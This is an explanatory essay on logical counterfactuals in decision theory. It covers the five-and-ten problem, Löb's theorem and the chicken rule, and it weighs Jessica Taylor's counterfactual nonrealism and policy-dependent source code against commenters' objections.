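# Counterfactual nonrealism and policy-dependent source code as alternatives to logical counterfactuals

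## Logical counterfactuals and the five-and-ten problem

A logical counterfactual is a supposition that a fixed computation returns something other than what it in fact returns. Decision theorists came to need such suppositions when they began to study agents that are computer programs and can read their own code. An agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each available action. But a deterministic program in a given situation returns only one action, so asking what would have happened if it had returned another means supposing something logically impossible. In "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals" (2020), Jessica Taylor argues against logical counterfactuals and offers two replacements: counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened, and policy-dependent source code, on which a different action would have meant a different program.

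Taylor's case begins with a robot that studies physics, discovers that it is a robot, and learns that its program is A. It believes that it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had made up to the moment of choice and finds that A returns X. It still wants to agree with its earlier self that it could have taken Y. If it could have, there is a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it takes Y, so in that world A returns Y given the same observations. But what A returns on given observations is a mathematical fact, like the product of 12 and 12, and A returns X. A world in which the robot takes Y would therefore need different mathematics, and anyone who knows what A returns can see that the description of that world contradicts itself.

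The puzzle does not arise for an agent outside its world, such as a person playing a video game. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and ask what each input would produce. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent embedded when it is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same pieces. An embedded agent's choice is another fact about the world, which the agent might work out before choosing.

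A policy is a function from the agent's possible observation histories to actions. Source code is the program that implements a policy, and one program cannot implement two different policies. A material conditional is "if P then Q" read as "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false. Timeless decision theory (TDT), introduced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is in Taylor's usage the rule of choosing the best action after updating on everything observed, taking into account the logical consequences of the choice. Updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai, is the rule of choosing the policy that looks best before updating on any observation.

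### How an agent proves its way to $5

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can fail if it tries to avoid impossible worlds by working out, in ordinary logic, what each of its actions implies. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a kind of agent that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. The agent has the complete code of the universe and of itself. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form "if I take action a, the utility is u", where "if" is the material conditional. Once it has such a sentence for each action, it takes the action with the highest u. An oracle tells it whether PA proves any given sentence, so its searches do not run forever. The agent makes one choice and has nothing to observe, so a policy here is just an action.

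"If I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $10" both have easy proofs. The worry is that "if I take the $10, I get $0" might also have a proof, and the agent might find it first.

The worry rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". It would be natural to expect that PA proves □P → P for every sentence P, since whatever PA proves is true. Löb showed that it does so only for sentences it already proves. If PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P:

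□(□P → P) → □P

Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the $5". Every line of Benson-Tilsen's derivation below is a theorem of PA.

1. If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5. This can be read off the code of the universe.
2. The agent finds the proof of line 1. (*)
3. If PA proves F, then PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, since it takes only one action.
4. If PA proves F, then PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", since a material conditional with a false first part is true.
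5. If PA proves F, then the agent finds the proof of that conditional. (*)
6. If PA proves F, then the agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. That is, □F → F.
7. By Löb's theorem, F.

Assuming that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent does take the $5, and its reasoning contains no false step. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true as a material conditional because the agent does not take the $10. A spurious counterfactual is a conditional like this one, which is provable only because the agent can prove it will not take the action.

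The two starred lines move from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof", which tacitly assumes that the agent knows a good deal about the order in which it finds proofs. For instance, it must know that it would find any proof that taking the $10 yields $0 before a proof that taking it yields something else. Without this knowledge, the derivation fails. Nor can the derivation work for every agent and both bills, because the same steps with the bills swapped would prove that the agent takes the $10, which would make PA inconsistent.

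An agent that looks at short proofs first takes the $10 in the bare version of the problem, where the honest proofs are very short, but this search order doesn't solve the problem in general. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the difficulty, has a variant in which the universe runs a long and complicated computation before it pays out the $10. The honest proof has to include that computation, so it can become longer than the spurious proof, which doesn't depend on the computation and stays about the same length. If the long computation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might choose correctly, but only because of the spurious proof.

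Uncertainty does not help much either, even though an agent that knows its code perfectly can still doubt its hardware and so might treat every action as possible. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Even when doubt keeps an action possible, the agent may form the wrong expectations about it. In their example, an agent nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to come with insanity and its consequences, so it goes left regardless of what is actually on the right.

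The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from self-referential sentences and three common assumptions about an idealised knower: it knows the consequences of what it knows, it knows that it knows them, and it knows every theorem. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief make these assumptions and become inconsistent once self-referential sentences are allowed. The paper constructs two weaker logics that avoid the result, but they give up something that most formal models of agents assume.

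### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed the best-known repair, and Slepnev (2011) proves that it works in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before the agent considers any conditional, it checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, after Slepnev's phrase about playing chicken with the universe.

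Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the rule never fires. Its presence in the code is still enough to exclude the spurious conditional. PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so if it also proved that taking the $10 yields $0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and no such proof exists. Only the correct conditionals remain, and the agent takes the $10. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box containing $1,000. The same reasoning leads the agent to leave the second box and collect the $1,000,000.

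Benson-Tilsen considers agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed, known order and record the first one that PA proves the action implies. Such an agent always records either the action's real payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proves that an action implies a wrong payoff, it also proves that the agent does not take the action, and therefore that the action implies every payoff, including the first on the list. Ties aside, the agent takes a worse action whenever that action's real payoff and first-listed payoff both exceed the first-listed payoff of the better action. For example, an agent whose list starts at $5 for the small bill and at $0 for the large one takes the small one.

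Only one way of searching guarantees the best action for agents of this class, and that is to start every list at infinity, or at the best possible outcome. With any lower starting point there is some universe in which an action has an enormous payoff and the agent never takes it. Starting at infinity is the chicken rule in another form, since an action that PA ruled out would get a recorded payoff of infinity, and the agent would then take an action that PA had proved it would not take. (When the lists start at the best possible outcome a spurious proof can survive, but only where the agent gets that outcome anyway.)

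Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the same idea in a procedure with no separate chicken clause. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that PA proves leads to that outcome, returning the first it finds. The procedure does well when it evaluates itself, but it can go badly wrong when it evaluates another program. For example, suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure is asked for the best action available to a program that always returns Low. If it tries Med before High, it finds a proof that Med leads to 3, because the program never returns Med, and it names Med as the best action. The chicken rule therefore protects an agent from one kind of bad proof about itself, but it doesn't provide a general account of what would follow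 if a computation had a different output.

Benson-Tilsen later published a more general argument and declared the 2014 report obsolete. The report compares search orders within one agent design, whereas the later argument covers any agent that halts whatever its oracle outputs about the provable payoffs of its actions. To do as well as possible in every simple universe, where a fixed table assigns a payoff to each action, such an agent must check for each action whether PA proves that the agent does not take it. The agent must take any action for which PA proves this, and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff. If it omits the check for some action, Löb's theorem yields a proof that it does not take that action, and raising the action's payoff by any amount does not change what the agent does. The argument still assumes that PA can prove what each action leads to. That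 assumption tends to fail when the universe contains a second agent with its own oracle, which is the case decision theorists care about most.

The rule has a drawback, which Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. The agent protects itself by ensuring that its own formal system cannot predict it, which looks like deliberate damage to its self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent free to edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural analogue for them is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. Troll Bridge, a later puzzle, targets agents that play chicken in this way.

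### Taylor's case against impossible worlds

If material conditionals need this many safeguards, one might return to impossible worlds and ask what happens in the world where A returns Y. Taylor objects that nobody has given a good account of such worlds and that, in a sense, nobody could.

Researchers who want logical counterfactuals largely agree with the first complaint. Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs them and that some seem intelligible. For example, we can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and a proof that P and NP differ would not obviously make that scenario unintelligible. But they knew of no formal method for handling logical counterfactuals that a decision theory could use, and they were not sure that a satisfactory one exists. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, advocates of functional decision theory, a successor to TDT, concede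 that every full statement of their theory that they know of requires nontrivial logical counterfactuals.

On the standard analysis of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in the P-worlds closest to ours. If P is impossible, there are no P-worlds and the conditional is true whatever Q is, which is useless to an agent comparing payoffs. Philosophers have tried to do better by adding worlds where logic or mathematics fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) surveys these attempts. Jenny (2018), *Counterpossibles in Science*, succeeds rather well in one restricted area. On its theory, it is true that if some algorithm could decide which sentences of logic are valid, some algorithm could decide which programs halt, but false that some algorithm could then decide all the truths of arithmetic.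 Both conditionals start from the same impossible supposition, but mathematicians already know which problems a machine could solve if given the answers to another problem, and these facts provide a basis for calling one conditional true and the other false.

The robot has no comparable guidance. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) separates worlds that obey classical logic from "anti-logical" worlds, where any sentence may have any truth value. A world where gold has atomic number 50 is of the first kind, so one can reason about it as usual. If the world where A returns Y also obeys classical logic, some part of arithmetic must fail there, since with arithmetic intact one could run A and get X. The system does not specify which part fails. If that world is anti-logical, its truth values are arbitrary, including the truth value of "the robot gets $10". The general difficulty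 is deciding which impossible worlds are most like ours, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "quite open".

An obvious candidate for the missing account is to leave a blank in the universe's code where the agent's action goes and fill it with each action in turn, as the honest proofs in the five-and-ten problem do. This requires first separating the agent from the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant remark is most of the work. An embedded agent has to do this from inside the world, where copies and predictors of it may be running in code it does not recognise. Taylor's first complaint is too strong if it is about impossible suppositions in general. As a complaint about decision theory, it seems to me to have no serious counterexample, because no existing account takes the description of a world and returns the payoffs of the actions an agent will not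 take.

The second complaint is that reasoning about a logically incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. A commenter on Taylor's essay objected that people entertain hypotheses all the time without harm. The commenter argued that "A returns Y" conflicts with what actually happened but is not incoherent in itself. On this view, the hypothesis causes trouble only if one mixes it into one's picture of the real world, and one can avoid that by considering it in isolation.

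Taylor answered that the contradiction doesn't depend on observation. Even if every memory of the robot taking X were erased, someone who supposed only that its program is A and that A returns Y could still run A, on paper if necessary, and find that it returns X. The contradiction would then be inside the sandbox, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. This seems right. The commenter's reply works for suppositions about events, where excluding the evidence leaves a consistent story, but the robot's supposition is about a calculation that anyone can repeat without that evidence.

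Impossible-worlds semantics accepts the contradiction but denies that everything follows from it. "A returns X" and "A returns Y" can both hold at a world where other sentences fail. Taylor's argument therefore does not show that every logic must collapse under a logical counterfactual. However, the more inference rules one suspends to contain the contradiction, the less one can work out about what the robot would receive for taking Y. At the most permissive worlds, nothing follows from a sentence except that sentence itself.

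One could also keep classical logic and forbid the reasoner to run A, or give it too little time to finish. The supposition then does no harm, but only while the reasoner doesn't know what A outputs. Taylor argues against realism about such worlds on these grounds, because an agent that gains computing power has to stop believing in them or its reasoning explodes. A weaker reasoner considers these worlds possible only because it knows less. Taylor does not think these objections are enough on their own, because a full refutation must also explain, without the impossible world, why it seems to the robot that it could have taken Y.

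## Counterfactual nonrealism

Counterfactual nonrealism, Taylor's first replacement for logical counterfactuals, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. The agent takes one sequence of actions and receives one sequence of observations. Before it acts, it does not know which action it will take, so several actions are possible from its own position. Taylor uses this ignorance to explain the robot's later feeling that it could have taken Y. The robot is right only in the sense that Y was compatible with everything it had worked out before it acted, which does not require a world in which A returns Y.

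An agent that accepts counterfactual nonrealism can still deliberate. For each available action, it works out what must follow if it takes that action, reading "if" as the material conditional. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. The proof-searching agents in the five-and-ten problem work roughly like this.

The conditionals are useful only until the agent knows which action it took. Suppose it knows it has taken the $10. It can now establish "if I take the $5, I get $5" just from the fact that the first part is false, and it can establish "if I take the $5, I get a million dollars" in the same way. Both were already true, because the agent was going to take the $10, but earlier it could establish only the first, from what it knew about the bills. Now that it can establish both, neither helps it compare the bills. Taylor writes that all the original conditionals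 become vacuously true, but strictly this applies only to those about actions the agent did not take. The conditional about the $10 still has content, although it now amounts to a statement that the agent got $10.

On this view, choice depends on a limit to what the agent has computed by the time it acts. A later version of the agent, or an outsider with more computing power, may not have that limit. An agent that becomes certain of its action too early loses its guide for choosing while it still needs one, which is how spurious counterfactuals lead to bad decisions.

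### Subjective implication decision theory

Taylor had already worked out a decision rule of this kind in "Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism". Critical agentialism explains what a statement means by how an agent that observes and acts could show it to be false. The agent can test "If I take this action, I will then observe O" by taking the action and checking whether it observes O. "I will take this action" cannot be a law for the agent, because the agent can break it at will. "I will take whatever action this program returns" cannot be a law either if the agent can run the program first and then do something else.

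The agent can nevertheless believe that it runs on a computer C, meaning that its observations and actions always match C's. To refute this by defying C, it would have to learn what C does at time t before t arrives. If it simulates C for t steps to find out, time t passes before it finishes. Taylor concludes that this limit on the agent's knowledge makes free choice compatible with determinism. The argument doesn't cover an agent that learns its action from a proof, as the agent in the five-and-ten derivation does, because a proof about a computation can be much shorter than the computation. Taylor later added a note to the essay conceding that the rule has trouble with spurious counterfactuals by default but can avoid it with the chicken rule.

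Under this rule, the agent chooses the policy it believes will return the most reward. Taylor admits that the rule is ambiguous when the agent only partly knows the rewards, but the agent's beliefs are definite enough in the standard test problems.

If the agent and the bills in the five-and-ten problem are physical objects, the agent's reasoning needs two steps. First, if the agent selects the $10, then C selects the $10. Second, if C selects the $10 at time t, then C will be holding that bill at some time between t and t + k, where k is the longest time it can take to pick up a bill. The same steps connect selecting the $5 with holding the $5, and the agent takes the $10.

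The twin prisoner's dilemma adds a second computer, C′, with the same initial state and dynamics as C. The agent receives 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. Both computers receive the same observations until the rewards arrive, so they must act alike. The agent therefore believes that cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 1, and it cooperates. Causal decision theory instead evaluates an action by the outcome of an intervention that changes only the action and its physical effects. This intervention changes what C does but not what C′ does, so defecting looks better by 1 whatever C′ does.

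In Newcomb's problem, the agent believes that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the first box if and only if the agent will take only that box. It follows that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one. The usual argument for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so both together hold $1,000 more than the first alone, whatever the predictor did. That argument holds the contents fixed while varying the choice, which the agent's beliefs do not allow. A nonrealist can also reject the complaint that the one-boxer left $1,000 behind, because it is a claim about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

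One commenter objected that an agent which regards its choice as undetermined will take both boxes. Taylor replied that the agent would take one box, because it believes the contents of the box are a logical consequence of its own action. It can believe this without knowing which action it will take.

The result is less comfortable in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Taylor first has to restate the problem because heads and tails never happen in the same world, so no observation could show that the predictor was wrong on tails about what the agent would have done on heads. In the restated version, the predictor makes its prediction before the flip and does not reveal it on heads.

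After seeing heads, the agent believes that it gets $0 if it refuses and loses $10 if it pays. It refuses. Had it chosen before the flip, giving heads and tails equal weight, it would have compared $0 with

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $10 = $499,995

and decided to pay. The rule is therefore dynamically inconsistent: the agent's choice after the observation conflicts with the choice it would have made for itself beforehand. Taylor suspects that the fault lies in picturing an agent as a single subject with one linear lifetime, who observes and acts at each step, but did not develop an alternative.

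Nonrealism does not require the agent to refuse. The agent could choose its policy before the flip, using ordinary conditionals about a choice it has not yet made, and then keep to it. But Taylor regards timeless decision theory as the natural partner of nonrealism, and an agent that has updated on heads no longer counts the tails payoff in its decision.

### The resemblance to evidential decision theory

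In the first version of the essay, Taylor listed evidential decision theory among the theories that differ from the new rule. Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking that action, whether or not the action causes the payoff. A commenter could find no difference between the new rule and evidential decision theory on any of the problems discussed, and asked about XOR blackmail.

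In XOR blackmail, the agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. It then receives a letter from a reliable predictor, who sends the letter if and only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. The agent can infer from the letter that if it pays, the house is sound and it loses $1,000, and that if it refuses, the house has termites and it loses $1,000,000. Taylor confirmed that an agent following the rule pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. An agent disposed to pay loses $1,000 whenever its house is sound, and still loses $1,000,000 whenever the house has termites.

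Taylor accepted the comparison and changed the essay to say that the rule agrees with timeless and evidential decision theory on the problems considered, but differs from causal and functional decision theory. Functional decision theory pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. By then, Taylor was unsure how timeless and evidential decision theory differ, except that evidential decision theory may have problems when an agent is sure of its own action.

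A little probability shows why the resemblance is so close. Let a be an action and Q an outcome. An agent that is certain of the material conditional a → Q gives no probability to a occurring without Q. So, provided it gives a itself some probability,

if P(a → Q) = 1 and P(a) > 0, then P(Q | a) = 1.

The two rules must agree when the outcomes are certain and the agent might still take action a. They differ when the agent is sure that it will not take a, because the conditional probability is then undefined on the usual definition, while a → Q is certain for every Q.

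Taylor claims that critical agentialism improves on timeless decision theory in its account of what the agent is reasoning about. Timeless decision theory identifies the agent with a computation and evaluates actions by imagining an intervention on the computation's output. That output is a logical fact, and Taylor finds it unclear what intervening on a logical fact could mean. In critical agentialism, the agent runs on a computer but is not identical with any computation, so it can ask what its action implies without first supposing that a mathematical fact is different.

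### Relativism

Suppose an engineer with a faster computer runs A while the robot is still deliberating, and learns that A will return X. The robot's belief that it will get $10 if it takes Y still has content. For the engineer, the same conditional is trivially true, and so is the conditional that the robot will get nothing if it takes Y. Taylor calls this a sort of relativism, since what is undetermined from one perspective may be determined from another. The drawback is that one agent has difficulty assessing whether another agent's action was good, because their different knowledge leads them to judge the conditionals differently.

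In the five-and-ten problem, an agent misled by a spurious proof takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. A bystander might call this a mistake because the agent would have got $10 by taking the other bill. If nonrealism is correct, there is no such fact. The bystander also cannot accuse the agent of a false belief, since "if I take the $10, I get $0" was true as a material conditional. The bystander can still criticise how the agent reasoned, or point to other agents who took the $10 and did better. But neither the bystander nor the agent can criticise the agent's past choices by appealing to what would have happened otherwise.

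A commenter on "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals" denied that any serious relativism follows, arguing that the perspectives are not equally valid because the agent that knows more is more right. This is correct about what the robot will do, which the engineer knows and the robot doesn't. But that same knowledge makes the conditionals about Y vacuous, so the engineer is in a worse position than the robot to assess the choice by using them to compare X with Y.

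A critic raised a similar objection in the comments on Taylor's earlier essay, arguing that the third-person view overrides the first-person one. On this view, an agent whose action is determined is wrong to think it undetermined, just as someone who feels like a million dollars but has no million in the bank is not a millionaire. Taylor replied that truth about what is determined is relative to a standpoint, as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. Before writing the essay, Taylor could truly believe that its appearance was not yet determined, and afterwards could truly believe that it was. The two beliefs are compatible because they belong to different times, and Taylor held that every supposedly third-person view is really a view from some other time and place.

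The critic answered that determinism is a claim about the whole universe at every time, so the earlier belief was false. Some physical quantities are relative to an observer, but not all are, so the claim that determination is relative would need its own argument. Taylor agreed that "determined" was a confusing word in the example and replaced it with "already happened". The critic accepted the revised example but did not see what it had to do with determinism. Taylor had never claimed to have proved the position, and the remaining defence was that nobody had found a contradiction in it.

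The critic has the stronger argument here. An event can be in the future at one time and in the past at another, but this does not show that whether it is determined depends on the observer. Nonrealism does not need that claim, however. Even if the robot's action was determined from the beginning of time, the robot did not know what the action would be, and it needs only this uncertainty to deliberate. The difficulty of assessing other agents remains either way.

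### Convention and truth

Nonrealism is different from the view that counterfactuals depend on social convention, though the two are easy to confuse. *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* discusses the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees the contents before choosing. It notes that statements of such problems may apply to the actual world alone or to counterfactual worlds as well. For example, if "the predictor is never wrong" covers only the choice the agent actually makes, an agent that sees the million and takes one box might say that it would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. If the statement also covers choices the agent does not make, the same agent would have found the million-dollar box empty had it taken both.

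A commenter who had been defending the conventional view asked Taylor whether it was a kind of nonrealism. Taylor answered that convention largely determines what every word means, so the answer depends on whether the convention defines counterfactuals, for instance by giving conditions under which they are true. If it does, the view is realist, just as there is a fact about whether a table is two metres long even though convention settles how long a metre is. If the convention gives no such conditions, the view is nonrealist, and counterfactuals might be more like expressions of attitude.

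A closer relative is the philosopher Ernest Adams's view that conditionals cannot be true or false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Counterfactuals*). On his analysis, they have only degrees of assertability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on counterfactuals). "If P had been so, Q would have been so" is assertable in proportion to P₀(Q | P), where P₀ represents the speaker's degrees of belief before learning that P was false.

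Edgington (2008) defends a related position in *Counterfactuals*. Suppose that 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot, and that you did not pick a red ball. It seems right to say that if you had, you would very likely have got one with a spot. On Lewis's analysis, however, the claim that you would have got a spot is certainly false, because in some of the relevant worlds you pick a red ball without one. Edgington concludes that the 90% measures how likely a spot is on the supposition that you picked a red ball, not the probability of any fact.

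Edgington also describes a disagreement in which neither side is at fault. Two people know that X, Y or Z committed a crime. One discovers that it wasn't Y and accepts "if X didn't do it, Z did". The other discovers that it wasn't Z and accepts "if X didn't do it, Y did". Both have reasoned well, and neither conditional has an objective probability for them to estimate. This closely resembles the relativism Taylor describes, but Edgington does not extend it to all conditionals. With a prediction such as "if you pick a red ball, it will have a spot", there can be an objective chance to estimate, and after the event one can be right or wrong about how likely a spot would have been.

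Taylor's view therefore differs from both of these. Taylor's agent uses the material conditional, which has a truth value but which Edgington rejects as an account of "if". Taylor denies that there is a further fact about the action not taken. Edgington's objective standard is also hard to apply to the robot, because if its program stays fixed, there was never a chance that A would return Y. Adams's analysis fits better because it refers back to beliefs held before the action was known, so a judgement about Y can still stand after the robot has taken X. An engineer could use the robot's earlier beliefs to ask whether X was a sensible choice given what the robot knew. That would restore one kind of assessment, but it would not show whether Y would have turned out better.

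Nonrealism is also distinct from Alan Hájek's counterfactual scepticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. On his view, "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false because quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that all the air would leave the room. A false counterfactual still has a truth value, so Hájek accepts that there are counterfactual facts, which Taylor's nonrealist denies.

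### Demski's test

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, asked whether a nonrealist may describe an agent as a function from observations to actions. He proposed that a counterfactual is real if it can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. The test case is counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed on the side (tails in Taylor's version) where the agent pays nothing and waits to see whether the predictor will reward it. A realist thinks there is a fact about what the agent would have done on heads. A nonrealist thinks there is only a fact about how the predictor computes "what the agent would have done", and that there is no correct way to compute it.

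Demski then compared three ways of writing the agent's response to heads. The material conditional "heads → pay" is automatically true once the coin has landed tails, so it cannot vary independently of its condition. The conditional probability P(pay | heads) is undefined once heads is ruled out. A nonrealist can accept both. The third, "A(heads) = pay", where A is the agent's program, can still be true or false after tails, so it passes the test for a real counterfactual. Demski inferred that anyone who treats the agent as a function has already accepted facts about what it would do if it observed something else.

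Taylor accepted this reasoning for observations that are logical facts, but not for sensory inputs such as the sight of a coin. What A returns on the input "heads" is a logical fact that anyone can compute, whichever way the coin lands. Stating it does not require supposing that A returns something other than what it does. Taylor wanted to avoid only logical counterfactuals, and had no objection to a causal reading of how a computer runs a program. Demski agreed that this avoided the problem, but still doubted that the agent should reason with the material conditional.

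The reply makes nonrealism narrower than its name suggests. By Demski's test, Taylor is a realist about what a program does on inputs it never receives. The view rules out facts about what would have happened if the program had responded differently to the same input. The predictor in counterfactual mugging therefore has a definite question to answer even after the coin lands tails, since it can run A on "heads". Taylor's earlier essay did not identify the agent with any program, so it had to move the prediction to before the flip.

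## Policy-dependent source code

Taylor's second replacement, policy-dependent source code, allows facts about what would have happened. It holds that an agent with a different policy would have had a different program. The robot that took X can therefore ask what would have happened had it taken Y, as long as it doesn't also suppose that its program would still have been A.

1. A program that halts returns one definite action on each observation history, so one program implements one policy.
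2. The robot's program is A, and A returns X on the history in which the robot learns this.
3. A robot that would take Y on that history has a different policy.
4. By step 1, that robot's program is not A.
5. A robot sees the program it really has, so that robot does not see A.

Taylor concludes that the original puzzle rests on a mistake. The robot varied its action but kept the earlier observation "my program is A", which would also have been different. Once the robot corrects this, it no longer needs to consider a world in which A returns Y.

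A commenter questioned step 5, which Taylor's essay takes for granted. Someone might show the robot a false listing of its program, and might have a motive to do so if the robot acts differently on different listings. A robot running another program could then read "A" and take Y. This weakens the conclusion about what the robot would have seen, but the puzzle does not return, because the deceived robot's program is not A and so nobody has to suppose that A returns Y.

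### An invented example with two programs

Suppose a robot reads the name of its program off a screen and then takes either X, which pays $5, or Y, which pays $10. The screen is always right. The robot runs one of two programs, invented here for illustration:

| Program | Action on reading "A" | Action on reading "B" | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | The robot reads "A" and takes X |
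| B | Y | X | The robot reads "B" and takes X |

A robot can read either "A" or "B", but it takes action X in both cases. It cannot take Y after reading "A", because only B responds to "A" with Y, and a robot running B never reads "A". It cannot take Y after reading "B" either, because B responds to its own name with X.

A robot that plans to take Y on reading "A" therefore has B's policy. It reads "B" instead of "A", so it takes X and gets $5, the same as with A. To get the $10, the robot needs a program that returns Y on reading its own name. If B returned Y on both readings, for example, the robot would read "B" and take Y.

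In symbols (which are not Taylor's), let c(π) be the program the robot would have had with policy π. The robot reads c(π) and takes the action

π(c(π)).

The whole policy π determines which program the robot has, and so what the robot reads. The policy's response to that reading then determines what the robot does. This is what Taylor means by saying that the action depends directly on the policy's response to seeing B and indirectly on the entire policy.

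### Linear interactive causality

Most formal models of agents assume that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions, an assumption Taylor calls linear interactive causality. In these models, the world has a hidden state, the agent's first action affects the next state, and no later action can affect an earlier observation.

Policy-dependent source code breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot reads its program at nine and acts at ten. If it had acted differently at ten, it might have read something different at nine. A commenter asked whether the assumption rules out backwards causation, and Taylor agreed that it does. However, no signal has to travel back from ten to nine, because the robot's program existed before both events and explains them.

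This approach makes analysis harder because an agent can no longer work forwards through its life one step at a time. Taylor suggested looking for simpler classes of environment where the linear assumption is safe, but insisted that nobody should use it for an agent that learns its own source code.

The view leads naturally to updateless decision theory. If the robot updates on reading "A" before it chooses, only A's policy is compatible with what it knows, so it has nothing to compare. It has to compare whole policies without taking the reading into account. Taylor describes the view as a way to interpret updateless decision theory when physics is deterministic and knowable. The theory already makes sense in problems that separate the agent from its environment and state what each policy leads to, but it is less clear how to apply it to an agent that is part of the world.

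Taylor thought this fixed the two main defects of nonrealism. The first is the difficulty of judging other agents. An engineer who has run A and knows that it returns X can still ask how the robot would have fared with another policy and get a non-vacuous answer. The second is inconsistency over time. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that compares policies as it would have before the coin flip pays when the predictor asks, so its earlier and later selves agree.

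Demski asked how far the agent's updatelessness should go. If the agent updates on what it sees, the view implies only that it might have had different code if it had acted differently, and Demski doubted that this solves much. If the agent ignores logical discoveries as well as observations, it will have poor beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour, because working that out takes computation. Taylor's answer was that the agent should use everything it can prove but choose its policy without updating on its observations. This requires a sharp line between logical and empirical uncertainty. Demski liked that feature because nobody had found a good way to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but also hated it because it still felt wrong for them to be so different.

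### Why Taylor drops the chicken rule

Taylor also claims that the view makes the chicken rule unnecessary. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem proves that its program, A, takes the $5. If it holds fixed that its program is A, the proof leads to the usual spurious counterfactuals about the $10. An agent that accepts policy-dependent source code instead reasons that if it took the $10, its program would not be A, so a proof about A does not establish what it would get.

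The proof remains valid, but the agent no longer uses it to evaluate the $10. This works only if the agent can set aside its knowledge that it runs A. In the five-and-ten derivation, the agent starts with the complete code of the universe, including its own, so "my program is A" is one of its premises. If it kept that premise, "my program is B" would be false, just as "I take the $10" was, and any conditional that assumed it would be vacuously true. The agent must therefore treat the fact that it runs A as an observation and ignore it when comparing policies.

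The agent then needs another way to learn how well the alternatives would turn out. Taylor assumes a world model that assigns to each policy a probability distribution over the observations the agent should expect. This model has counterfactuals about policies built in, and physical theories only partly determine it. Demski had asked whether the agent would still need to explore, that is, to try actions that look worse in order to learn about them. Taylor replied that this depends on how good the world model is, and that every approach faces the problem of learning a good one. That is a fair reply, but the view still doesn't show how the agent gets good conditionals, although it removes one source of bad ones.

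### What else would have been different

Demski objected that policy-dependent source code may only move the contradiction further back, for instance to a conflict between the supposed program and the process by which programmers wrote the real one. Taylor answered that the supposition has to include earlier events as well. An agent that finds itself running B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something led them to do so. The difference must ultimately come from different initial conditions, laws of physics, random events or indexical facts (facts about where in the world the agent is). In the last case, the world could contain both an A-robot and a B-robot, and the supposition would be about which of them the agent is.

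Taylor admitted that the theory was not worked out, but saw no sign that it would be logically incoherent. This is an advantage over logical counterfactuals, because there is no contradiction in supposing that a programmer typed different code.

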